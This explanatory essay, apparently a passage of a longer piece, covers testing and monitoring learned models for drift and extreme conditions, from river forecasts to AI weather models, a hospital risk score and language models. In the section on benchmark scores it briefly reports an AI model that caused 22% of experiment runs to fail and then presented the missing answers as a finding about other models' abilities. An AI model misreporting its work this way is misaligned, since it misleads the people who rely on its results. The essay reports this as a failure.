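| Measure | Google | AIFL |
|---|---|---|
| Median modified KGE | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Median NSE | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gauges with the higher KGE | 57% | 43% |

AIFL did better at 55% of the gauges with catchments under 1,000 square kilometres, and Google's model did better on most larger rivers. AIFL's KGE was below zero at 125 gauges, and Google's predictions were also poor at 44 of those. The extra rainfall data may explain much of Google's lead, so we can't tell from the comparison which network is better designed.

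The evaluation is evidence that Google's system predicts daily flow accurately on rivers with gauges. It did not compare the two systems' flood alarms, and it could not test either system on rivers without gauges, where a global model is most needed.

### Scoring every forecast

To score forecasts later, an operator has to save each one as issued, along with the date, the model version and the weather data behind it. If staff adjusted the result by hand, as California's forecasters do with some snow measurements, the operator should save the unadjusted version too, because good adjustments can hide the fact that the model is failing.

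No single score is enough, because the average error shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high but not whether their range is right. If an 80% range is correct, the actual runoff should fall below it in one year out of ten, above it in another one out of ten, and be well spread inside it in the rest. Runoff that keeps landing near the bottom of the range is an early sign of overestimation, even if it never falls outside.

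Seasonal forecasts produce only one result a year, so collecting enough results to judge them takes a long time. The California-Nevada River Forecast Center's *Water Resources Forecast Verification Help* describes how the centre got 34 years of results from one version of its system. The centre reran its current system for every day from 1990 to 2023, using weather reforecasts for the first 15 days of each forecast and past climate data after that. But a rerun leaves out the mistakes and late data of real operations, so it can't replace scoring the forecasts that people actually received.

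### Correcting the model with new gauge readings

A forecaster can also use the latest gauge reading to correct the model's current state without changing its parameters. Hydrologists call this data assimilation. Suppose the leaking bucket from earlier holds 100 mm and releases 5% a day, so it predicts 5 mm of runoff. If the gauge shows 4 mm, the forecaster can lower the stored water to 80 mm, which matches today's reading and lowers tomorrow's forecast.

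A neural network has no labelled store to adjust, but Yang, Ji and colleagues at Penn State University found another way to include the readings. In *Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation* (2025), they trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model starts with 72 hours of random numbers and removes the noise in 50 steps until a plausible record of river flow remains. The last 24 hours of that record are the forecast.

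To include new readings, the researchers use a technique called inpainting, which image generators use to fill in a missing part of a picture:

1. Take the gauge readings for the five hours before the forecast begins.
2. At each step, add the same level of noise to those readings as the rest of the record still has.
3. Put them in place of the network's own values for those hours.
4. Let the network remove more noise from the whole record, so that the forecast hours become consistent with the readings.
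5. Every few steps, add some noise back and remove it again, to smooth the join.

In 516 US catchments, the network had a median NSE of 0.774 without the readings, and the researchers report that adding them considerably improved its flood forecasts. Tkacik (2026) explains in *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods* that the network needs no retraining to use the readings and also works without them. The tests used reconstructed weather, so they don't show how well the network would do with real weather forecasts.

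Such corrections can hide a failing model. If the bucket model overestimates the flow every day and the forecaster lowers its storage every morning, tomorrow's forecast may look good while the forecast for next month gets steadily worse. The operator should record the corrections too. If they average zero, the model is probably sound, but if they nearly always remove water, something in the model or the rainfall data is wrong.

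### Retraining and keeping the old model

If the corrections are consistently in the same direction, the operator may need to retrain the model on newer data. The auditor noted that the department's estimates of runoff into Lake Oroville, the largest reservoir in California's State Water Project, relied partly on data from 1962 to 2002, when runoff was about 20% higher than in the latest ten years. Dropping older years reduces that bias but leaves the model fewer droughts and floods to learn from.

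A model may also need retraining when nothing has changed in the catchment. AIFL learned the biases of the weather forecasts ECMWF issued between 2016 and 2019. If an upgrade to the weather model changes those biases, AIFL's corrections could immediately start introducing errors.

AIFL's fine-tuning shows why an operator should compare the old and new versions on each river before switching. The operator can then keep the old version running in the background on the same weather data while it remains a useful reference. If both versions get worse, the weather data or the river has probably changed. If only the new version gets worse, the retraining is the more likely cause.

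A different kind of model is a better source of warnings than another version of the same model, because two versions tend to share mistakes. The federal centre's forecasts provided such a warning in March 2021, months before anyone could measure the full season's runoff. But the department had no agreed plan for what to do when the two forecasts were far apart. It could have decided in advance to widen its published range whenever they differed by more than a set amount.

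### A rule for withdrawing a model

Without a rule set in advance for when to replace a model, people can explain away each failure as an exceptional year. The rule needs a measure of the model's performance, a limit that triggers replacement, and a replacement that is ready to run. The auditor asked the department to publish similar criteria for when its new model would be accurate enough to use. In 2023 the department had a plan for the new model but no specific standard of accuracy.

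Suppose an agency withdraws a model if the actual runoff falls below its 80% range in at least three of the last ten years. For a sound model, the chance of a low miss is 10% a year. For a faulty one, suppose it is 30%. If the years are independent, the rule works like this:

| Low misses needed in ten years | Chance of withdrawing a sound model | Chance of withdrawing the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
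| Two | 26% | 85% |
| Three | 7% | 62% |

An agency with a good replacement can use the stricter rule, but one whose only alternative is an old equation may prefer to wait for a third miss. Combining catchments gives more data, but much less than the same number of independent catchments would, because one dry spring can cause misses in all of them.

Ten years is also a long time to rely on a faulty model, so the agency can add a rule that depends on the inputs, such as switching to another model when the soil is much drier than in most of the training years. That rule could have taken effect in March 2021, before the April forecast went out.

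### How slow change escapes a yearly review

A yearly review can catch a sudden failure like California's but miss a slow one. Suppose the random error in a model's seasonal forecasts has a standard deviation of 20%, and the catchment changes so that the model overestimates runoff by 1% more each year. A reviewer investigates any year with an error above 40% in either direction. After ten years the bias is 10%, but the chance of an investigation that year is only 7%, compared with 5% for a model with no bias.

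Averaging the errors over many years works better, though slowly. A conventional test at the 5% level has a 14% chance of detecting the bias after ten years and a 65% chance after twenty, by which time the model overestimates runoff by 20%. Persistence from year to year makes detection harder, as it does for trends in river flow.

Comparing the model with a second one can reveal bias sooner. Much of the random error comes from unpredictable weather that affects both models alike, so it largely cancels out when the reviewer subtracts one forecast from the other. If the second model has no drift and its random errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first model's, the chance of detecting the bias after ten years rises from 14% to 49%. The comparison fails if both models lack the same process, as many conceptual models did in the Australian drought, because they will then drift together.

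Regular retraining can make slow change harder to see. If the agency retrains the model every year and compares each version only with the last, it sees a difference of about 1% each time. It should also compare the results with those from a fixed period and with those from a version it never retrains.

### Why all of this depends on gauges

Each of these tasks requires flow measurements that continue after the model goes into service.

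| Task | What it needs from the gauge | What a gap does |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts | Flow for the period forecast | Leaves the error unknown, often for the largest floods if they damage the gauge |
| Correcting the state | Readings from the last few hours or days | Lets errors build up until readings resume |
| Retraining | Several recent years, including wet and dry ones | Leaves the model fitted to older conditions |
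| Comparing models | The same years for both | Shows that they disagree but not which is right |
| Applying a withdrawal rule | An unbroken count of misses | Delays the decision or biases it |

The gauge also has to stay consistent. Most gauges measure the water level, and hydrologists convert it to flow with a rating curve, which goes out of date if a flood reshapes the channel. A model can then seem to drift when only the measurements have changed. When Taccari and colleagues found two gauges with largely overlapping catchments but very different flows, they discarded both, because training the network on them could not have shown which record was correct.

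Only 2,003 (11%) of the 18,588 catchments in AIFL's training data had continuous flow records for the recent years used to test the model. The number of available records drops sharply after 2015, partly because many of the collections that supplied them haven't been updated since 2018 or 2019. Many of the gauges without recent records may still be working, but their readings can't be used to check the model until they are added to the collections. The remaining records come disproportionately from large rivers, so small catchments, where floods rise fastest, get the least checking.

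## Applying these practices to other learned AI systems

Hydrologists who need a river model to work in a changed climate test it on contrasting conditions, check how it responds to inputs outside the range of its data, build in what they know will not change, and keep comparing its output with measurements once it is in use. Each practice has an equivalent for other learned systems.

| Practice | AI weather model | Hospital risk score | Language model |
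|---|---|---|---|
| Test on contrasting conditions | Withhold the strongest storms from training | Test on later patients or other hospitals | Test on facts newer than the training data |
| Probe responses beyond the data | Forecast an invented storm | Change one measurement in a patient's record | Change one fact in a question |
| Constrain what cannot change | Enforce the balance between wind and pressure | Stop predicted risk from falling as a known danger rises | Check citations and sums with ordinary software |
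| Monitor with continuing ground truth | Compare forecasts with weather stations | Follow what happens to patients | Have experts grade a sample of answers |

AI weather models are the most similar to learned river models. Both learn from records of a physical system, and both have physics-based alternatives.

### Forecasts of record-breaking heat

A physics-based weather model uses equations to calculate how air and heat move. An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours by training on a reanalysis, usually ERA5.

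*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The comparison covers cases in 2020 when a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, each counted for one grid cell at one time.

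GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times across all weather conditions, but HRES did better than all three AI models on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The more a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Their forecasts behaved as if they had a soft cap, much like the LSTM's output cap in extreme rain.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this compares two different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 or 42 °C, with equal probability, and the record is 40 °C. A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, 39 °C, so it never forecasts a record. A single physics-based run gives 36 or 42 °C and forecasts a record half the time. If the run is no better than a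 coin toss at picking the right value, its mean squared error is 18 and the network's is 9, so the network is more accurate overall even though it is useless for warning of records.

Scoring only the days on which a record fell favours any model that forecasts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues had also scored the cases in which the forecast exceeded the record. HRES still did better than the AI models. But the AI forecasts were still averages, so the test doesn't answer Wessel and colleagues' objection. According to Physics World, the team is now testing AI models that give probabilities.

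Wessel and colleagues did so for 2022, with two AI models from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. Each produces an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts from which a user can read off probabilities. They compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both as issued and after a statistical correction for its past errors. One of their measures was the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

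The outcome is 1 if a record falls and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Heat records over land | ECMWF | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |

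The AI models gave better probabilities than either version of the physics-based ensemble. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but it forecast too many.

The two studies are compatible. A warning service that used the AI models Zhang and colleagues tested, and raised an alarm when a single forecast passed the old record, would miss heatwaves. A service that uses probabilities would have done better with the newer AI ensembles, at least for heat in 2022. Wessel and colleagues covered only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble.

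The result also depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with HRES-fc0, ECMWF's starting point for each new HRES forecast. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 coincide. The AI ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's when HRES-fc0 was the reference, but their developers had also fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. As a more independent check, they used 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF's.

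### Cyclones stronger than those in training

A record temperature in one place may be normal somewhere else, so the AI models may have learned from similar heat in another region. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test, which removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressures, and those in Category 5, the strongest class, have pressures below about 970 hectopascals (hPa) in ERA5.

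Researchers trained 25 networks of the AI weather model FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015, and tested them all on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Strengthen fairly realistically, but not enough |
| A random quarter, sparing strong cyclones | About the same |
| All tropical data with pressures below 988 hPa (roughly Categories 3 to 5) | Barely get below 980 hPa |
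| The same, but only in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic | Strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa |

When the networks trained without strong cyclones started from a storm that was already strong, they predicted that it would weaken. They predicted this for Hurricane Lee in 2023, but its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Yet these networks predicted everyday weather as well as the others did, so an ordinary score would not have revealed the problem.

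This is strong evidence about FourCastNet, since the networks differed only in their training data. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave the same way because they learn similarly, but training was too expensive for them to check.

Newer AI models do well on real cyclones when no cyclones have been withheld from their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI ensembles on 178 cyclones, 53 of them from 2025. For 41 of the 2025 storms, enough ensemble members contained a recognizable cyclone to compare forecast positions. In about 90% of those 41, FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did.

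However, FGN's peak winds were too weak, while those of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The reference was again HRES-fc0, which comes from ECMWF's forecasting system, so the comparison may favour ECMWF's ensemble. An emergency manager could therefore use FGN to decide where to evacuate, but should use another source for wind strength.

Storms can also take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

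A tester can go beyond recorded storms by inventing one, as hydrologists do with design storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a differentiable weather model to calculate which small changes to the initial weather would make the storm turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before it struck the US East Coast. The altered Fiona followed a similar track and had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. A tester could give the same starting weather to several forecasting models and see which produce the storm. However, the storm may be implausible if the model that generated it is inaccurate.

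### Wind and pressure in the forecasts

Wind and pressure in a cyclone have to be consistent with each other. Above the layer where friction slows the air, the pressure force pulling air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards:

*g* × slope = *V*² / *r* + *f* × *V*

Here *V* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre, *g* is gravity and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. At 50 km from the centre and 20° from the equator, the surface should rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre if the wind is 50 metres per second, and by about 1.4 if it is 25. A forecast that combines the steeper slope with the weaker wind is physically inconsistent, and a tester can see this without knowing what the real storm did.

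Sun and colleagues found that storms in ERA5 obey this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts break it within about 200 km of the centre. The networks trained on all the data broke it too, yet they forecast strong cyclones fairly well. The imbalance therefore doesn't explain why the networks trained without strong cyclones failed, and enforcing the balance might not help them. Enforcing conservation of mass similarly did little to help models predict extreme floods.

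AI models also learn some physical relations that nobody built in. In the forecasts that Chalumeau and colleagues examined, stronger winds went with lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the reference data. Google DeepMind trained FGN to predict each variable at each location separately, without rewarding it for getting the combination right. This is encouraging, but a correlation across many storms is much easier to satisfy than a balance at every point within a single storm.

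### A risk score for US veterans

Every week, the US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their estimated chance of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. It uses a logistic regression that was fitted to 2016 data and went into use in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to the patients of five successive years and compared the scores with what happened to them. They mainly studied the 10% of patients with the highest scores, whom the agency treats as high-risk. The table is based on the yearly figures they report.

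| Scores from December | Patients who went to hospital or died | Share of flagged patients who did | Share of those patients whom the score had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

Between the first and last years, the share of flagged patients who went to hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant 18,288 more false positives. The agency used the flagged group to track how many high-risk veterans received palliative care, so the palliative care figure came to describe a different group of people.

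But the last column hardly changed, so the formula was still flagging about half of the patients who were later hospitalized or died. It always flags a tenth of all patients, and fewer patients were hospitalized or died in 2020. If the formula had flagged exactly the same share of those patients in 2020 as in 2016, the accuracy of its flags would still have dropped to 14.4%. The lower number of hospitalizations and deaths therefore accounts for almost the entire decline.

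Kolla and colleagues refitted the formula without the inputs that had shifted or mattered most, such as the number of outpatient visits, but the drift did not shrink. An agency in this position might do better to flag fewer patients than to build a new model.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the scores for 2016 to 2018 and associate the later decline with the pandemic. The pandemic probably does not explain all of the decline, because most of it had already appeared in the scores from December 2019. The 90 days that followed ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals.

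Studies of other medical models show that the age of the data is a poor guide to how well a model will keep performing. Two of them report AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

- For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a model on each year from 2008 to 2017 separately and tested all ten versions on 2018. The study gives an AUROC of 0.85 for the oldest data and 0.88 for the newest.
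- *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports an AUROC of 0.92 for a model in cross-validation on 2020–2023, but 0.59 on patients from 2024.

The second test had only 60 patients, so the true value could be between about 0.47 and 0.70, but even the upper end is far below 0.92. Drug resistance in bacteria can change within a year, while the signs that an intensive-care patient is close to death probably change much more slowly.

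Hospitals can set limits in advance for when to reject a model, as a water agency can for its forecasts. *AEGIS* describes a monitoring scheme for medical AI and gives an example for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scheme tests each new version of the model on the same 4,067 patients and rejects any version that detects fewer than 65% of the cases. A separate alarm responds to large changes in the incoming data, which tests on a fixed set of past patients cannot detect.

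### Language models and the age of a test

Language models learn from text written before a cutoff date and then answer questions about a world that keeps changing. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small language models on web text from a single year and tested each one on every other year. The error grew steadily with the number of years between training and test data. It grew faster when models were tested on text newer than their training data than when they were tested on older text, and a model in use always has to deal with newer text.

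They also scored 19 openly available models on 12 collections of dated tasks, including medical questions, patents and court citations, and tried to predict each model's accuracy in the following year. Predictions based only on the latest year's score had an average error about a third smaller than predictions based on the mean of all past years. Suppose a model scores 80%, 76%, 72% and 68% on questions from four successive years. Its mean is 74%, but a user should expect something closer to 64% next year.

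Performance can also improve over time. GPT-5.6 got worse over the years at predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but better at answering questions about the news, so a user has to measure the trend for each task.

How a tester writes the questions can hide the decline. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from scientific papers published over 26 months. Eight leading models did no worse on papers published after their training data ended. When the study turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, a decline appeared.

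The most direct counterpart of a changed catchment is a question whose correct answer has changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on language models and changing laws, cites a test of eight models on medical questions where new evidence had overturned the earlier answer. Accuracy fell sharply, and the models often gave the old answer, which the older literature in their training data still supported.

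### Benchmark scores and a user's own tasks

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results on a user's own tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. All six, including the two that top the index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

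A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models at the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that such a score is still a failure, because a manager would send the work back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run an experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities.

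Models with similar scores on an overall index can also have opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, although GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics and trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.

A model's overall rank on tests built from professional work may not show how well it will do a particular job. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A law firm should not rely on such a ranking until it has tried the models on its own cases. Klemeš's scheme likewise matched each test to the intended use.

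### Whether more data removes the problem

If a model fails in conditions missing from its training data, training it on more data may help. In the cyclone experiment, networks that had never been trained on a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific could still forecast one there because their data included strong cyclones elsewhere. The Hong Kong study also suggests that some relations are stable enough for old data to remain useful.

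But the same experiment shows that the content of the training data matters as well as the amount. Removing a random quarter of the data made almost no difference, while removing a similar amount that contained the strong cyclones ruined the forecasts. The networks also had plenty of examples of equally low pressure in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. The training data have to include events with the same mechanism and strength as the ones the user cares about.

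A larger model also does not make up for old data. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) found that increasing a language model's size did not by itself stop its decline on newer text, and Luu and colleagues (2022) found that further training on recent text recovered only part of the loss. Regular updates still help. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) found that the gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month widened over time.

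A language model with recent training data may still not reliably recall the papers it was trained on. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check citations, concludes that this problem matters as much as the training cutoff date.

When the correct answer has changed, more old data can make a model's answer worse, because most of it supports the old answer. The user then has to give the model the new information directly.

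Developers can also create the missing data. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Zhang works, lists simulated extreme events, new training methods and hybrid models among the possible remedies for AI weather models (KIT, 2026). Simulation is promising where a trusted simulator exists, but there is no comparable simulator for next year's laws or the next pandemic.

### Where the comparison with rivers fails

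A hydrologist can reject a projection that creates water without waiting for future observations, because water is conserved. Language and social life have no conservation law, but they do have narrower rules. For instance, a cited court case must exist, and a law can't apply before it takes effect. Software can check these rules, but an answer can satisfy all of them and still be wrong.

People also adapt to a model, which rivers do not do. If a bank's fraud detector stops transfers above €1,000, thieves will start sending €990. Fraud then shifts to where the detector is weakest, so a test on past fraud will overestimate how well it will do. Hydrologists have to construct such a worst case with an adversarial test, but banks normally face it in practice.

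A model's output can change the data that its developers later use to test or retrain it. Suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients, of whom 180 would become seriously ill, and extra care prevents 60 of those illnesses. The record then shows 120 correct flags instead of 180, which understates the model's accuracy. A model retrained on that record will underestimate how much danger such patients are in. Language models face a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on two large collections of web pages, and the estimated share was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Detectors make mistakes, but some of the text available for training future models clearly comes from earlier ones. Hydrology has a milder form of the problem, because reservoir operators who act on a forecast change the flow downstream but can record how much water they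 released.

Finally, the correct answer may never be known. A gauge measures tomorrow's flow whether or not anyone forecast it, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it. In medicine, even the diagnosis can be uncertain. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* used standard clinical criteria to identify patients with sepsis, which don't always match a physician's review of the case.

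Hospitals still need to check a model's performance despite such uncertainty. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before researchers at a large academic centre tested it independently. At that centre, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Uncertainty about the diagnosis could not plausibly make this a good result.

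### A deployment decision

Suppose a charity answers 1,000 questions a week from tenants about housing law. It wants a language model to draft the answers, which an adviser will read before sending. The software gives the model the current law along with each question. The charity is choosing between two models, and the government is planning a major reform of housing law. All the figures here are invented.

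**Contrasting conditions.** The charity collects 400 questions that its lawyers have answered and separates out those whose answers changed under a recent reform. The reform took effect after both models' training data ended.

| Questions | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged by the reform | 340 | 95% | 90% |
| Answer changed by the reform | 60 | 75% | 90% |
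| All | 400 | 92% | 90% |

Model A has the better overall score only because the reform affected few of the questions. If the planned reform changes half of the answers, A's expected score drops to 85% and B's stays at 90%. A is the better choice only if fewer than a quarter of the answers change. The charity chooses B, but the second row has only 60 questions, so the charity should collect more before signing a long contract.

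To test responses beyond the data, the lawyers rewrite the supplied law so that landlords must give seven months' notice, a period no real law has used. They then ask 100 questions that depend on it. Unlike hydrologists with a design storm, they know the right answers because they made the rule. Model B applies the new period in 88 cases. Ten of its 12 failures involve tenants covered by two overlapping rules, so the charity decides to send such questions straight to an adviser.

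**What cannot change.** Ordinary software, not the model, calculates every deadline from the dates. The software also checks that each section of the law cited in a draft exists and was in force on the relevant date. If a draft fails this check, the software sends it to an adviser. It can't check whether the cited section supports the advice.

**Continuing ground truth.** Tenants rarely report whether the advice was right, so the charity has to measure the model's accuracy itself. Each week a lawyer answers 50 randomly chosen questions. The lawyer doesn't see the model's drafts, because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when their own judgement would have been better, a tendency that *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls automation bias. The charity will stop using the model if at least 10 of the 50 drafts are wrong.

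| Model's true error rate | Chance of stopping it in a given week |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in the test | 2% |
| 14.5% | 18% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 25% | 84% |

If the error rate doubles to 20%, the charity has about an 80% chance of noticing within two weeks. But if a small reform affects 5% of the questions and the model gets all of those wrong, the overall error rate rises only to 14.5%, and the charity will probably not notice for several weeks.

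The charity therefore adds a rule that doesn't depend on counting errors. It knows when each new law takes effect, so from that day it sends every question on the topic to an adviser. The model can draft those answers again only after it passes a new test on them.
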